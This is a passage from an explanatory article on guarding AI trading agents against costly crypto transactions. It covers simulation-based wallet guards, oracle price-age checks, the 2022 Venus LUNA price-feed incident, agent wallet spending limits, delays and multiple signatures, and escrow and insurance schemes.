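Code that added missing limits had the same effect. Identical workflows produced 14 to 17 unsafe trades without the code and none with it. But the code didn't change existing limits, even loose ones. In a follow-up test with 36 combinations of trade size and limit, two unsafe trades got through. Capping every price-impact limit at 3 percent stopped both, but Kumar and colleagues designed this cap after seeing the failures.

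Units were also a problem here, because a limit written as "0.5" could mean half a percent or 50 percent. For 53 outputs with unlabelled limits, reading numbers below one as fractions instead of percentages changed 17 outcomes and made seven trades unsafe.

### Conditions that cover the whole wallet

A minimum output protects one token in one swap. Ghosh's full guard extends the idea to everything that the wallet holds:

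1. It simulates the transaction and records how each balance would change.
2. It checks that the loss stays below 3 percent of the amount spent plus $25, and that total losses in the session stay below $5,000. This has to hold for every price within 0.5 percent of the reference price.
3. It turns the result into conditions. The wallet may not pay out more than in the simulation and must receive at least 99 percent of what it received there. Other conditions cover approvals, the ownership of contracts and the amounts that approved recipients receive.
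4. The wallet, which is itself a smart contract, runs the transaction and the conditions together, and cancels everything if one condition fails.

The table compares this guard with a simulation alone and with an allowlist, a fixed list of permitted contracts, functions and recipients.

| Guard | Harmful scenarios stopped (of 140) | Stopped when something changed after the check (of 50) | Harmless scenarios that went through (of 120) |
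|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 71.4% | 10 | 83.3% |
| Simulation and policy | 57.9% | 0 | 97.5% |
| Simulation, policy and conditions | 93.6% | 50 | 97.5% |

In 40 of the 50 cases with a late change, the conditions cancelled the transaction. In the other 10, the transaction went ahead with no loss to an attacker, because the conditions left no room for a profitable attack.

The condition on recipients corrects a mistake in an early version of the guard. Some tokens deduct a fee from each transfer. In ten scenarios, that fee rose after the check, and the recipient got only 10 to 70 percent of the amount sent. Checking the sender's balance alone would not have revealed this, because the wallet paid exactly the simulated amount.

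The guard failed in nine scenarios, each a series of trades that lost about 1.8 percent apiece, which the 3 percent rule allows. The session budget kept the total loss to at most $4,760, but each new session starts with a new budget.

It also wouldn't stop the order for 5,000 XYZ if the purchase moved the price by less than about 3 percent. The fund would pay $100,000 and receive tokens worth nearly that much, so there would be almost no loss to detect. The fund's 5 percent rule therefore has to be a separate condition.

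False blocks were rare in single transactions but more common over time. In five sessions of 40 ordinary transactions each, 183 of the 200 went through when exchange prices matched the guard's reference price, but only 155 did when exchange prices drifted from it. A guard with an outdated reference price therefore refuses honest trades. The guard also refuses any deposit into a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, unless the owner has authorised it, because money leaves the wallet and nothing comes back immediately.

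The checks added about 41,000 units of gas, which Ghosh estimates would cost $0.10 to $3.08 depending on how busy the network is, cheap for a $10,000 purchase. Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios, so the percentages don't predict how well the guard would work elsewhere. The result for late changes is more general because it follows from running the check and the transfer in one step.

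### Price oracles and the age of a price

All these limits need a reference price, and a contract has to get it from an oracle. Every update costs gas, so an oracle feed usually publishes a new price only when the market has moved by a set percentage (the deviation threshold) or when a set time has passed (the heartbeat). Each price comes with a timestamp, and a contract that uses the price should check

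current time − timestamp ≤ heartbeat + a small margin

Suppose a feed has a threshold of 0.5 percent and a heartbeat of one hour. A 50-minute-old price is then normal, and if the feed is working, the market has probably moved less than 0.5 percent since then. An age limit of five minutes would block sound trades in a quiet market, while a limit of 24 hours would accept prices from a feed that had stopped updating for almost a day. The 50-minute-old price in the XYZ trade was much less reliable because the research module had read it from a website once, and nothing would have updated it after a large move.

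The threshold also adds to the slippage limit. If the feed still shows $2,985 when the true price is $3,000, a minimum set 0.5 percent below the feed price is about $2,970, so the fund can lose about 1 percent on a trade that passes both checks.

### Venus and the LUNA price

Venus is a lending service that lets people deposit one token as collateral and borrow others against it. In May 2022 it kept using a price from a feed that had stopped updating. No language model was involved, but Venus's contracts acted on the feed's output the way an agent's action module acts on another module's report.

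As the token LUNA collapsed on 12 May, its price feed from the oracle provider Chainlink reached a price floor at about 09:20 UTC and stopped at $0.107, according to Venus Protocol's account. The market price fell to about $0.01, but Venus still accepted LUNA at more than ten times that. The Venus team noticed the gap four hours later and paused the service at about 15:15.

By then, two accounts had deposited 230 million LUNA, according to a Venus statement quoted in The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022). Venus valued the deposit at over $24 million, but its market value was about $2.3 million. The accounts had borrowed around $13.5 million against it, and the difference between the loans and the collateral's market value is the $11 million in the headline. Venus later put the shortfall at about $14.2 million.

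If the feed's timestamp had stopped along with its price, an age check would have blocked new loans once the last update was older than the heartbeat. It wouldn't catch a feed that kept publishing its floor price with new timestamps. To catch that, the contract has to reject a price at the edge of the feed's permitted range or compare the price with a second source. Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol* notes that a LUNA price below $0.10 may have seemed unthinkable when Chainlink set up the feed.

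Venus promised to monitor its price feeds, switch to a fallback when a feed stops or deviates too far, and pause a single market if there is no fallback. Even a recent price can be wrong. In March 2026, a configuration error at the lending service Aave undervalued one token by about 2.85 percent and set off about $26 million in forced sales of collateral, according to *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations* (Miller, 2026).

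### Spending limits and approved recipients

Wallet rules limit the damage when a wrong transaction passes every other check. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) ranks wallets by how tightly they restrict an agent. At the lowest level, the agent holds the private key and can sign anything. At the next level, the wallet's contract enforces spending limits and lists of permitted contracts. Above that, a separate program must simulate and approve each transaction before anyone can sign it.

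Several companies now sell wallets for agents, and their starting limits differ widely. The table draws on documentation from the USDC issuer Circle, the exchange operator Coinbase, the wallet providers Cobo and human.tech (*Policy Controls*), and MetaMask (*Outflow policy*).

| Wallet | Spending limit | Who can loosen it or approve more |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 100 USDC a month unless the owner sets other limits | The owner, with a code sent by email |
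| MetaMask (Guard Mode) | A rolling 24-hour limit that the owner sets at the first transaction | The owner approves anything above it |
| Coinbase | Caps per payment and per session | The owner, but not the agent |
| Cobo | Caps set separately for each mandate | Nobody, once the mandate is active |
| human.tech | None at first; it recommends $50 a day for real money | The owner, who approves every transaction until then if two-factor authentication is on |

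Circle's default is the safest for an owner who changes nothing, although it would also block the fund's $10,000 purchase.

Circle's caps cover only USDC and EURC, its euro token, so they don't limit how much of the XYZ token the agent can send. They also don't apply to existing approvals. If an agent approved a contract to withdraw 100,000 USDC and the contract has withdrawn 10,000, it could still withdraw the other 90,000 without going through Circle's checks. The agent should therefore approve only the amount each purchase needs.

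Two versions of the same product can also differ in what they let agents do. According to Coinbase's documentation for one version, agents can pay for online services but can't send money to an arbitrary address. The documentation for Base, Coinbase's own blockchain, lists tools in the command-line version for sending USDC to any address and swapping tokens.

Adding a strict rule doesn't always make a wallet stricter. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, a transfer goes through if it satisfies any one of the agent's policies. An agent with a $100 policy for daily purchases and a $5,000 policy for emergencies can spend $5,000 whenever the transfer meets the emergency policy's conditions. The protocol requires a person to authorise any change that widens the agent's permissions, so that person has to consider the combined effect of all the policies.

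### Delays and several signatures

A wallet can delay a large transfer for an hour or a day, which restores some of the review time that blockchains remove, but a delay is harmful when something must be stopped quickly. Blizz Finance, another lending service, used the same LUNA price as Venus. Rekt reports that a timelock, a built-in delay on changes, kept its team from reacting in time. Blizz lost about $8.3 million and didn't plan to reopen, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt*. Delays should therefore apply to payments and to changes that loosen the rules, while a pause should take effect immediately.

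A wallet can also require several signatures, such as from two out of three keys, so that one faulty module can't pay on its own. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that buy and pay, warns that the extra time this takes may be too long for high-frequency trading. Venus needed several signatures for its pause, which came almost two hours after its team noticed the problem. Its account doesn't include how much of that time the signatures took.

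Like any second check, the second signer needs its own source of information. For the fund, the action module could hold one key and a small program could hold another. The program would recalculate the order from the live price and the 5 percent rule before signing. A person would hold the third key, for orders that the program refuses.

### Escrow and insurance

Some proposals accept that errors will get through and arrange who pays for them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, describes the Agentic Risk Standard, which researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller companies published in April 2026. It has three layers:

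- An escrow account holds the agent provider's fee until someone has verified the work.
- The provider posts collateral before its agent can touch the customer's money.
- An underwriter can assess the risk, charge a premium and reimburse the customer if the agent fails.

Escrow is enough for a report or a slide deck, where the customer risks little more than the fee. A trading agent needs access to the customer's money before anyone can judge the result, so the other two layers matter more.

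The premium has to cover at least the probability of a loss times its size. If one in 1,000 of the fund's $10,000 orders lost everything, insurance would cost at least $10 an order. At one in 50, it would cost at least $200, probably more than many trades earn. The researchers acknowledge that the main difficulty will be pricing this risk accurately. An underwriter needs to know how often a particular agent, with its own checks and limits, loses money in real use, and the available tests don't measure that.

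MetaMask already offers cover of up to $10,000 a month for losses on eligible transactions that its system marked as safe. An owner would have to check the terms to see whether this includes buying a genuine token at a bad price or in ten times the intended amount. For trading agents, Circle's documentation recommends starting with small amounts and validating the approach first.
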